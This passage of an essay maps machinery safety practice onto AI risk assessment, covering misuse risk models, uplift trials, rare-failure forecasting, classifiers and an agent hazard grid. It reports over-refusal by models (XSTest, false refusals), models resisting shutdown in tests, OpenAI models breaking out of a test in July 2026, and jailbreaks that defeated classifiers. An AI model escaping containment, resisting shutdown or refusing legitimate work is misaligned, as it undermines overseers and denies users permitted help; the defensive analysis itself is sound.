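| Tired nurse acts on a wrong dose | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Chatbot encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Attacker uses the model's help to release a pathogen | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |

An assessor could argue for raising or lowering the scores in several cells by a point, but not those in the severity column. The scale ends at one person's irreversible injury, so a fatal dose and a pandemic both score 4. It does not cover financial harm, so a fraud that empties a pensioner's bank account would not qualify for even the lowest score.

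The assessor could instead score exposure for one user, just as the designer scores one press and not every press sold. The exposure scores would then differ again, since the nurse may ask about doses every night and most people never do. But the result would not count the number of users, so a fault that injures one user in a million would look negligible even with a billion users.

Longer scales would help. If each point stood for a factor of ten, adding points would be the same as multiplying the underlying numbers, and a million deaths would score six points higher on severity than one death. Wisakanto and colleagues' broad bands work much like this. But the assessor then needs at least a rough number for each element, and those numbers are hard to get for AI.

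### Multiplying actors, attempts, success and harm

The organisation SaferAI has tried to produce them for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors to get the expected damage per year. One covers ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals steal a company's data, encrypt its systems and demand payment. Without AI, the calculation is:

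10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

The attackers must complete every step, so their chance of success is the product of their chances at each one. For example, they have an estimated 90% chance of collecting the data once they are inside and an 80% chance of encrypting the systems at the end. The damage per attack consists of about $650,000 in recovery costs and an average ransom of $165,000, assuming that 30% of victims pay $550,000 and the rest pay nothing.

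Unlike the hybrid tool, this chain puts no upper limit on the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the damage. It also shows where AI could increase the risk, since a model might attract new criminals, speed up existing ones, help them past a difficult step or lead them to richer victims.

To estimate those changes, the team asked experts questions such as how likely an attacker would be to complete a certain step with an AI that could solve security puzzles up to a certain difficulty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the team would prefer to link an AI's abilities directly to risk but relies on expert judgement, as the nuclear industry does. The judgements varied in quality. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently overlooking the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level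 of AI ability.

Nine experts worked on the ransomware case. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's account of the project, estimating one scenario this way costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play five experts, and they repeated this simulation on the ransomware case for comparison. With the AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' most likely figure for ransomware was $103 million a year, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.75 billion.

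The $103 million figure is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, while the $102 million figure is a simple product of best guesses, so their closeness does not mean that AI made no difference. Seven of the nine scenarios showed some increase in risk. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. In their models, they assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders do not improve.

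Even the starting point, the yearly global cost of cybercrime, is uncertain. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviews 27 estimates and notes that security vendors may have commercial reasons to inflate theirs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion figure.

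Asking a narrower question can give a more useful answer. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) covers only programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. It works from the attackers' capability, through their willingness to attack, to the damage. It estimates that if a freely available AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the rare, powerful exploits such a worm needs, given three months of full-time work, the expected damage from the first major worm attack would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

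Halstead and Righetti also asked 17 to 21 experts and forecasters per survey round to estimate the overall risk directly, and got increases of about three to five times. The agreement between the two methods gives some reassurance about the size of the effect. The estimates of timing have not held up well. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, and Halstead and Righetti already call both dates conservative.

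### How much a model helps a novice

Researchers can estimate one link in the chain, the chance that an attacker succeeds, by experiment instead of expert opinion. In an uplift study, they give one group access to a model and another group only the usual resources, then compare the results.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public laboratory trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading language models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, while the other half had only the internet.

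Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and tended to get further through the procedures. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of that summer might therefore have reduced novices' chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

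Computer-based tests gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Language models can more easily help someone answer a question about a virus than keep cells alive, so a developer that used this result in a risk model would probably overstate the chance of a successful attack. The laboratory result has a different weakness. A trial takes months to run and analyse, and by then developers have usually released more capable models.

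Developers also run smaller trials before a release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices used either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. This comparison is a sensible way to judge what Beam's release would add. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the sample contained a large outlier and was so small that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even the trial with 153 people had so few successes that it could have missed a doubling.

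### Thresholds in place of probabilities

Most developers avoid the multiplication by relying on the capability thresholds in their frameworks. A developer can then test before release whether the model can do a certain thing, instead of estimating how likely harm is or how many criminals might use the model.

Thresholds leave out more or less of the risk estimate depending on their wording. In the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared, OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Google DeepMind's applies to one that helps enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, because an ability causes little extra harm if few attackers have access to it. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to ISO's idea of risk, but applying it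 requires estimating the harm.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tries to make such terms precise for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines material uplift as the increase over what an attacker could achieve with search engines and other public sources, in scenarios with at least 100 casualties. One of its criteria is that users succeed with a given frequency, so the framework still relies on a probability.

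SaferAI objects to thresholds because people interpret them differently and companies can revise them when they become inconvenient. Thresholds also don't measure what a safeguard achieves. A filter that stops nine in ten attackers leaves the AI model's capability unchanged but lowers the estimate in a risk model by up to 90%.

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that outsiders could check. A model would reach the lowest level by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget and a preset number of attempts. In their data, no model did this before 2026. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview in six.

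Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. The proposal therefore requires the lower end of that range to be above zero, but a single success is always enough for that, so the rule amounts to requiring at least one completed attack. The computing budget matters more, because models get further when they can work for longer, and a model that fails every attempt on this budget might succeed on a larger one. The team found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to propose any number.

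### Rare failures at scale

A model can pass every trial in a test and still pose a large risk. If it fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in 10,000 trials is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This is 5% when *p* is about 0.0003, so a perfect score lets a developer conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot with a billion conversations a day would fail 300,000 times a day. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once a day on average, the developer would need about three billion trials without a failure, equal to three days of the chatbot's traffic.

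Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information from a small test. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that it refuses at first may work on the thousandth try. They measured how likely each prompt was to work, which they call its elicitation probability, instead of recording only whether it worked. A test would normally miss both a prompt that works once in 1,000 tries and one that works once in a billion, but the first is much more worrying.

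The next step is to measure how much more often the most dangerous prompt works as the number of prompts grows. In a hypothetical example, the most dangerous of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 prompts works once in 1,000 tries.

| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one works | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−4, or 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 10^−3, or 0.1% | measured |
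| 10,000 | 10^−2.25, or 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.69, or 2% | forecast |

Between the first two rows, the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it will shrink by a quarter again with every further tenfold increase. In general terms, if *p* is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

ln(1/*n*) = *a* × ψ + *b*, where ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

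Jones and colleagues fit the line's constants *a* and *b* to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test, then extend the line. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records.

They tested this method on several 2024 Claude models, using prompts that requested instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes in the main experiment, the figure was 72%. A forecast that is too low makes a model seem safer than it is. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

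They also forecast how often a model would choose a misaligned action, such as resisting shutdown, under different standing instructions from the companies that use it. The average error was 5 percentage points. The tests used multiple-choice questions, though, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

Even if the worst prompt has a low estimated chance of working, many prompts that each have a tiny chance can together make at least one success likely. The method can also estimate this combined risk.

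A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 2% could mean anything from 0.2% to 20%. For most of the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. The largest forecasts covered hundreds of thousands of prompts, far fewer than a popular chatbot receives in a day. Most seriously, the method assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. This is plausible for nurses' questions about doses but not for attackers' prompts, because attackers adapt.

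### The charge of false precision

Numerical risk estimates can look more reliable than they are. ISO warns that scores may give "a false impression of numerical accuracy" and suggests grouping them into high, medium and low. This criticism applies more to AI risk models than to scores for an industrial press, because the models give their results in dollars.

In the online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a commenter, Fabien, argued that experts may agree on each narrow question and still disagree about the total. Multiplying their answers then hides the real uncertainty in a structure that the organisers chose. That structure may also omit what matters most. SaferAI's models treat the factors as independent, but if ransomware became more profitable, more criminals would take it up and companies would spend more on defence. Fabien would rather show experts the AI and ask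 them directly how much damage they expect.

SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked a broad question may each imagine a different attack. Writing down every factor lets critics see where they disagree. SaferAI also pointed to nuclear power, where the first large probabilistic study of reactor safety was published in 1975. The American regulator partly rejected the study's findings in 1979, but the study had identified seemingly minor events as the main source of risk, and such events led to the Three Mile Island accident that same year.

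The nuclear example is better evidence for using a model to find weak points than for trusting its total. A regulator that set a limit of $500 million a year for ransomware damage could not tell from SaferAI's range, $9 million to $1.75 billion, whether AI had pushed the damage past that limit. The same model could still help a company decide which step of an attack to make harder. SaferAI accepts that the fixed structure is a major weakness and would like to ask experts for totals as well, as Halstead and Righetti did. When it published the work, it had not yet compared its models with real incidents, so it did not know whether their totals were too high or too low.

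## Reducing risk, and keeping safeguards from being defeated

If the estimated risk is too high, the designer has to reduce it. ISO sets out three kinds of measure and the order in which the designer must try them.

### Design, safeguards and information

Suppose a machine mixes a chemical powder whose dust damages the lungs. Under the three-step method in ISO's October 2025 draft, the designer could proceed like this:

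1. Inherently safe design. The designer changes the process to use granules, which give off less dust than powder.
2. Safeguarding. An enclosure with an extractor captures most of the remaining dust.
3. Information for use. The manual explains how to fill and clean the mixer, warns about the dust that still escapes and specifies a mask.

The granules protect workers even if they take no precautions. The extractor can clog, or a worker may switch it off because of the noise, and the mask protects only someone who wears it. ISO gives much the same reason for the order of its steps. Measures built into the machine itself are likely to remain effective, but even well-designed safeguards can fail or be defeated, and users may not follow instructions. Design is also the only step that can eliminate a hazard.

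ISO tells designers to allow for the relatively low reliability of training, skill and protective equipment when they estimate the remaining risk. None of these may replace a practicable design change or guard. Starting early also helps, because changes to a machine are usually cheaper and more effective before it is built, according to ISO's practical guide.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), legally requires the same order and specifies what the third step must contain. The instructions must warn against the ways of misusing the machine "that experience has shown might occur". A manufacturer that learns that workers clean the mixer while it is turning must therefore warn against it, in addition to taking the first two steps. Sales literature must not contradict the instructions on health and safety,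 so an advertisement cannot show someone doing what the manual forbids.

### How often people defeat guards

Defeating a guard means bypassing or disabling it. This is probably the best-studied misuse of machinery, although IFA, the research institute of the German accident insurers, knows of only one systematic investigation. That investigation, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), used two questionnaires. One asked for general estimates, and 940 people returned it, about 65% of them inspectors or company safety specialists. Inspectors used the other to record 202 actual cases in metalworking companies.

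In *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), the experts surveyed estimated that people had defeated just under 37% of all protective devices, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. These figures are impressions, not a count. Company safety specialists, who see the machines every day, gave a lower estimate of just under a third.

The full report, which the insurers' umbrella body DGUV has put online, gives reasons for defeating guards. When asked in general why people do this, respondents mentioned saving time, pressure to perform or higher output in 43% of their answers. In the 202 cases, about a quarter of operators said defeating the guard made the work faster. Others wanted a better view of the process, and just over 9% said they could not do the work otherwise. Where people had defeated guards for automatic running or for setting up,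 roughly 30% to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do the job.

Defeating a device was also easy. It took about 12 minutes on average, and in three quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy a tool. In ten cases the manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a key or a code. Of the machines, 58% dated from 1995 or later, so old machines were not the main problem.

Two other findings matter for designers:

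- Operators underestimated the danger. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated it at 2.53 on average, compared with the inspectors' 4.23.
- A temporary fix often became permanent. In more than two thirds of cases where someone had defeated a guard for a particular task, nobody restored it for normal running. About 5% of operators did not know that the guard on their machine no longer worked.

Inspectors recorded 27 accidents and 13 near misses on the 202 machines, but could not attribute all of them to the defeated guards. The sample is also biased towards changes an inspector can see, so it probably underrepresents changes to software.

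IFA repeated the exercise from 2020 to 2022 with an online survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals. Respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had defeated safeguards, 10% of them permanently, according to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. The most common occasions for defeating them were troubleshooting and clearing faults (63.3% of respondents), setting up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%).

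The earlier figure of 37% concerned protective devices in metalworking, while the later figure of 27% concerned machines in all industries, so the fall doesn't necessarily show progress. In wood and metal companies alone, the later figure was 39.6% of machines. There is therefore little sign of improvement in the industry that the first study examined, even though 57.3% of all respondents believed that defeating safeguards had become rarer over the previous decade.

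Half the respondents said that a superior had known of a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents reported defeated safeguards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and were about twice as likely to report a resulting accident. This is a correlation, and companies with tolerant managers may also have worse machines. HSE, the British safety regulator, found in a small study of computer-controlled machine tools that both managers and operators regarded defeating interlocks as the norm.

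### The incentive to defeat a guard

These results suggest asking what an operator gains by defeating a guard before asking how to prevent this. ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on guards, includes a procedure for doing so. Its 2024 final draft defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action that bypasses or disables an interlock by hand or with readily available objects.

The assessor fills in a table with a row for each task, such as setting up, changing a workpiece or troubleshooting. Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster from a maker of safety switches, reproduces it. Two questions come first:

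1. Is the task permitted in the machine's current operating mode?
2. Can someone do the task without defeating the guard?

The assessor then rates what the operator would gain without the guard as none, minor or substantial. Gains include speed, convenience, precision, a better view, less physical effort and fewer interruptions. IFA's *A new app* (2018), which describes a free tool for the same procedure, treats even a minor gain as a sign of an incentive. If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the machine is not safe, whatever the ratings.

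A technician may have to adjust a milling machine while watching the cutter. The door has to stay closed, but its window is small and coolant covers the glass. Defeating the door's interlock would let the technician see much better, and the adjustment may be impossible otherwise. A stronger switch would not solve this problem and would give the technician more reason to tamper with the switch.

The standard's main remedy is to remove the incentive to defeat the safeguard, either by changing the design or by adding an operating mode for the task. The milling machine could have a larger window, or a setting-up mode in which the door may be open but the cutter turns slowly, and only while the technician holds down a button. Either change would make the safe way of doing the job the easy way. The assessor looks for ways to make defeat harder only if some incentive remains. These include fixing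 the switch permanently, placing it out of reach or coding it so that a spare part from another machine does not work.

DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, uses a similar sequence of preventing, obstructing and detecting defeat. It states that when a safeguard impairs the work, defeating it is foreseeable misuse, which the manufacturer should have considered when designing the machine. Manufacturers should also monitor how people use their machines after the sale and have service staff report defeated guards to the design department.

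An operator in a hurry may defeat even a convenient guard, and the guide accepts that people will defeat a device that is very easy to defeat even when they gain little. Still, the survey results support making safeguards convenient. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, which are generally less of a hindrance.

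### Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

For AI models, the measure closest to replacing powder with granules is filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Before training, a developer removes, for instance, documents about how to make pathogens more dangerous, so the model never learns what they contain. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, applies this to models with published weights. Its full title includes the phrase "tamper-resistant safeguards", but under ISO's definitions filtering is closer to inherently safe design, because it keeps the dangerous knowledge out of the model instead of blocking users' access to it.

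This matters most when the weights are public, since anyone can then remove a filter that sits outside the model. Someone who wants to add knowledge the model lacks has to find the material and train the model on it, which takes more skill than switching off a filter.

Filtering harmful material out of training data has so far been only partly effective. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2025, removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third, without noticeably lowering its scores on harmless subjects. The rest of the advantage remained either because the filter had missed documents or because the model could work out some answers from ordinary science.

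Filtering has three other weaknesses as a design measure. A search tool can supply what the training data left out. A strict filter may also remove biology that doctors and vaccine researchers need. And some hazards have no separate body of knowledge to remove. For example, finding a security flaw to repair it takes largely the same skill as finding one to exploit.

Machine designers also limit force and speed, so that a moving part cannot injure anyone even if it hits them. The equivalent for AI is a limit on affordances, described earlier. If an airline's chatbot can refund at most 50 euros, a persuasive passenger may get 50 euros they are not entitled to, but no more. The limit has to be built into the payment system, not just the chatbot's instructions, and it has to cover repeated requests, because otherwise the passenger could collect the 50 euros many times.

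### Whether refusal training is design or a safeguard

Most developers also train their models to decline harmful requests. One could call this inherently safe design, which ISO defines as a change to a machine's design or operating characteristics that does not use guards or protective devices. Refusal training fits this definition because it changes the model's weights and adds no separate part.

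The location of a measure is a poor test of whether it counts as design, though. ISO puts design first because it tends to remain effective when people try to get round other measures. Refusal training often fails when people try to get round it, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute observed with reframed requests. The training makes the dangerous ability less likely to appear but leaves it in the model, much as an interlock inside a machine's casing leaves the hazard in place.

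The answer is different when the hazard is a tendency rather than an ability. A chatbot that flatters users is hazardous because of how it usually behaves. If further training makes it flatter users less often, that reduces the hazard itself, much as a quieter motor reduces noise at its source. No separate safeguard has to block the flattery, and most users have no reason to bring it back.

The same technique can therefore count as design or as a safeguard, depending on the risk. For weapons knowledge, a developer should count refusal training as a safeguard and assume that some people will defeat it. Training against flattery or reckless advice can count as design, but only if tests show that the change lasts through long conversations, not just the first few replies.

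### Filters in front of and behind the model

Developers also use classifiers to screen what users type or what the model answers. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that blocks whatever looks dangerous. It is the nearest equivalent to an interlocking guard, and like a guard it can fail by letting a dangerous request through or by stopping legitimate work.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Claude at Anthropic with 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak attempts. Adding classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They also increased computing costs by 23.7%.

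Outside testers attacked an earlier prototype for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a whole range of forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable. The later version was more usable, but a participant in a public challenge in February 2025 found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic and other developers have changed their classifiers since, so these figures are a better guide to the trade-off than to how current products perform.

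Even a small rate of false refusals affects many people. If the 0.38 points were exact, a chatbot with a billion conversations a day would wrongly refuse 3.8 million more of them. If one conversation in a million were malicious, that would be about 3,800 additional wrongful refusals for every malicious conversation. Almost everyone the classifier stopped would be a legitimate user, just as almost everyone who encounters the guard on a milling machine is.

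### Access levels and operating modes

Developers can make a filter less of a hindrance by using different settings for different users. For example, a developer could let a verified vaccine laboratory see answers that the filter blocks for the public.

The European Union's machinery regulation requires a lockable mode selector on machines whose operating modes need different protective measures, unless the manufacturer uses another method to restrict certain functions to certain categories of operator. If a machine has to run with a guard removed or a protective device disabled, the selected mode must meet four conditions at once. These conditions are also a useful checklist for running an AI model with reduced safeguards.

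| Condition for the machine | Possible equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|
| The mode disables all other operating modes | The unfiltered version serves only the approved test or user |
| Hazardous functions run only while someone holds a control | The run stops unless a person keeps confirming it |
| Hazardous functions run only at reduced risk, without hazards from linked sequences | The model works in isolation, with no route to other systems |
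| Nobody can set off a hazardous function through the sensors | Text from a web page or file cannot start an action |

If a machine cannot meet all four, the manufacturer has to provide other protective measures that make the area safe to work in.

OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026, which shows why the conditions should be used together. OpenAI had tried to meet the third condition by restricting the models' internet access. When that failed, the second condition might have limited the damage, because the evaluation would have stopped unless staff decided to continue it. Staff under pressure might still have chosen to continue, as machine operators do.

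Access levels create their own hazard, because an attacker can steal a verified user's account or pretend to be a researcher. The developer has to add this to the hazard list, just as a machine designer has to consider who could copy the key to the selector.

### Usage policies and system cards

The third step for AI consists mainly of usage policies, on-screen notices and system cards. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, known weaknesses and safeguards. It can serve as part of the manual for a downstream provider because it describes some of the remaining risks, but few members of the public are likely to read one before asking a chatbot about their medication.

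The Machinery Regulation suggests two improvements to the warnings and instructions for AI models. First, warnings should name the misuse known from experience. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes applies to every answer, so users soon stop noticing it. A lawyer looking at a list of cases would learn more from a notice beside it that other lawyers have filed invented cases in court. Second, the regulation requires manufacturers to adapt the wording and layout of instructions to the general education they can reasonably expect of non-professional users, which a long technical document does not do.

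Better wording has limited effect on someone who is not in a state to act on it. In the Raine case, for example, OpenAI reports more than 100 referrals to support resources. A designer following the three-step method would treat such a record as a reason to return to the first two steps rather than rely on more referrals.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot is the clearest example of a design that depended on people heeding warnings. It steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to supervise it at all times and be ready to take over. Tesla stated this in the manual, and the car alerted drivers if it did not detect their hands on the steering wheel.

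The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated Tesla's Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for example because the data were insufficient or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

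The misuse was inattention, which the machinery list has included since 1991 as normal carelessness. A system that drives well for hours gives people little to do, so their minds wander. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for how freely Autopilot could operate. It also criticised the name, which suggests that the driver is not in control. Under the EU's machinery rule, sales literature that gave that impression would be hard to reconcile with a manual that said the opposite.

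A designer who followed ISO's order would first have limited where the system works, then added reliable monitoring of the driver's attention, and turned to the manual and alerts last. The manual described Autopilot's steering function as intended for controlled-access highways, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. Some drivers found the steering wheel check enough of a nuisance that they bought a device to fool it, and NHTSA ordered the seller to stop selling it in 2018.

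In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States, though it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that added more prominent alerts and more checks on the driver. Four months later, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another into whether the update was enough, because updated cars had also crashed. It was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

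The Autopilot case shows that a manufacturer can predict a misuse, warn against it repeatedly and still leave it as the easiest way to use the product. The alerts may have prevented some crashes, but nobody knows how many. The crash numbers also do not show whether Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving, which would require comparing distances driven on similar roads.

### The incentive to get round an AI safeguard

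The table from ISO 14119 works for AI products with few changes. In the following examples, the ratings are only illustrations.

| Task | Possible without a workaround? | Gain from a workaround | Way to remove the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist asks which dose of a drug is fatal | not if the filter refuses | substantial: gets an answer | access level for verified professionals |
| A security engineer tests the company's own network | only in part | substantial: saves days | access level limited to that network |
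| A programmer has an agent edit 200 files | yes, with 200 approvals | substantial: avoids interruptions | approval only for risky actions, in an isolated copy |
| A lawyer checks the cases in a chatbot's draft | yes | minor to substantial: saves an hour | a link from each case to the court's database |

In the first two rows, the safeguard blocks legitimate work. These products fail IFA's criterion before anyone rates the gains, although IFA wrote the criterion for machines, where a guard rarely has to keep out people who want to cause harm. For the programmer and the lawyer, the safeguard is their own attention, and they defeat it by approving or filing without reading. If the agent allows it, the programmer may turn approvals off for one tedious job and leave them off for the next, as most operators in the German cases did with their guards.

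Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024) built *XSTest* to measure needless refusals. It contains harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer program that has stopped responding. Some of the models they tested refused many of these questions, apparently because of single words. Those models are now old, but refusals of this kind explain why a legitimate user might reword a question and try again.

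The test does not measure whether false refusals push many people into workarounds. The German studies make this likely, because the guards that people defeat are the ones that hinder work. But a refused chatbot user can open another company's product in a few seconds, an option that a machine operator usually lacks. False refusals may therefore send people to less protected models more often than into workarounds. A developer could partly measure the workarounds by counting in its logs how often users reword a refused request and then get a harmless answer.

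An operator who defeats a machine's interlock may lose a finger, but a pharmacist who gets round an AI model's filter to check a fatal dose harms nobody at the time. Harm can follow later if legitimate users share a method that also works for people with worse intentions. Legitimate users' attempts to get round filters also make it harder for investigators to pick out malicious ones.

Removing the incentive to defeat a safeguard does not stop attackers, who will adapt to whatever blocks them. The developer also needs the second half of the ISO procedure, which makes defeat harder and detects it. Removing the incentive for other users makes that second half easier. Suppose that 10,000 people a day try to get round a filter and ten of them are malicious. If a verified access level meets the needs of 90% of the others, about 1,000 people a day still try, and the malicious share rises from 0.1%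 to about 1%. Investigators would then have about a tenth as many cases to check, provided that none of the ten had also obtained verified access.

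## A hazard identification for a frontier model, worked through

This section applies the machinery procedure to an invented general agent that is built on a frontier model and browses the web, sends email and makes purchases for its users. The agent's features come from real products of 2026. The grid, the records and the estimates of work below are illustrations.

### The agent and its limits

Most of the features belong to dots, the personal agents OpenAI launched in September. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects, and a separate check runs before it acts. Users must be at least 18, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security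 guide based on OpenAI's help pages. A dot is supposed to ask before it pays or books anything, and the user has to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money.

The advertisement's "everything" doesn't give an assessor a usable limit. It also conflicts with OpenAI's advice to users of its older ChatGPT agent to avoid vague prompts like "Check my email and handle everything." More people will see the advertisement than the help page, so the assessor should expect users to enter that prompt. The AI Act counts promotional statements towards a system's intended purpose, so the prompt might not be misuse under the Act.

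The assessor can state the limits in terms of what the agent can act on and who can reach it.

| Limit | The illustrative agent |
|---|---|
| Affordances | a web browser, the user's email, a payment card, a computer in the cloud, a memory of earlier work |
| Access | paying subscribers, plus anyone who can put text in front of the agent through a web page, an email or a document |
| User groups | adults by rule, but also teenagers on a parent's account, people in distress and people who have never used an agent |
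| Others exposed | the people it writes to, the people its users write about, and the shops it buys from |
| Time | the agent keeps working between chats, sometimes for days |

Teenagers are on the list despite the age rule for the same reason that a press designer considers children.

### The grid of 240 cells

ISO gives press designers a list of 15 tasks to go through. Nobody can write such a list for an agent that takes any instruction, so the hazard identification uses a grid of actors, capabilities and affordances instead.

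| Dimension | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | hurried or careless user; vulnerable user; user who means harm; outsider who plants instructions; another company's agent; the developer's own staff | 6 |
| Capability | researching people and products; summarising; writing persuasively; imitating someone's style; operating websites; writing and running programs; working unattended; finding ways round obstacles | 8 |
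| Affordance | browser; email; payment card; cloud computer; memory | 5 |

This makes 6 × 8 × 5 = 240 cells. An actor is any person or system whose behaviour starts the trouble. Another company's agent is an actor because the AI Act's definition of misuse includes interaction with other systems, and the developer's staff are actors because a test led to the July 2026 breach.

Each cell stands for a question, such as whether a hurried user could come to harm, or harm someone else, because the agent can operate websites and has a payment card. The assessor can answer yes without knowing whether the user is buying shoes or a plane ticket.

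If the developer adds a tool, the assessor has 6 × 8 = 48 more cells to check. Another capability would add 30 cells, and another type of actor would add 40. The grid has fewer cells than the 600 combinations for the press only because its entries are broad. For example, "writing persuasively" covers both a job application and a threat, so one cell may need several records.

### Screening the cells

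The team asks two questions about each cell:

1. Within the limits, could this actor cause or suffer harm by way of this capability and this affordance?
2. Does another record already describe the same route to harm?

Harm here includes loss of money and privacy, which ISO's definition leaves out. The team sets a cell aside only if the answer to the first question is no, and merges it with another if the answer to the second is yes. It may not set a cell aside because the harm looks small, since judging severity comes later. It also may not set one aside because a safeguard blocks the harm, since people defeat safeguards. The team records the safeguard as an existing measure.

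Part of the result might look like this on 1 December 2026.

| Cell | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried user, operating websites, payment card | record | The user may approve the wrong order |
| Outsider, summarising, email | merge | Same route as instructions hidden in a web page |
| Vulnerable user, operating websites, browser | set aside | The agent cannot sign in to betting or loan sites |
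| Staff, imitating someone's style, payment card | set aside | Test accounts hold no real cards |

The third reason stopped being true the next day, 2 December, when OpenAI let dots sign in to "supported websites" with saved logins once the user approves. If the illustrative agent gets the same tool, someone with a gambling problem could have it place bets while they sleep, unless the developer excludes betting sites. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI had not published a list of the supported websites as of 3 December, so an outsider cannot tell whether betting sites are excluded for dots.

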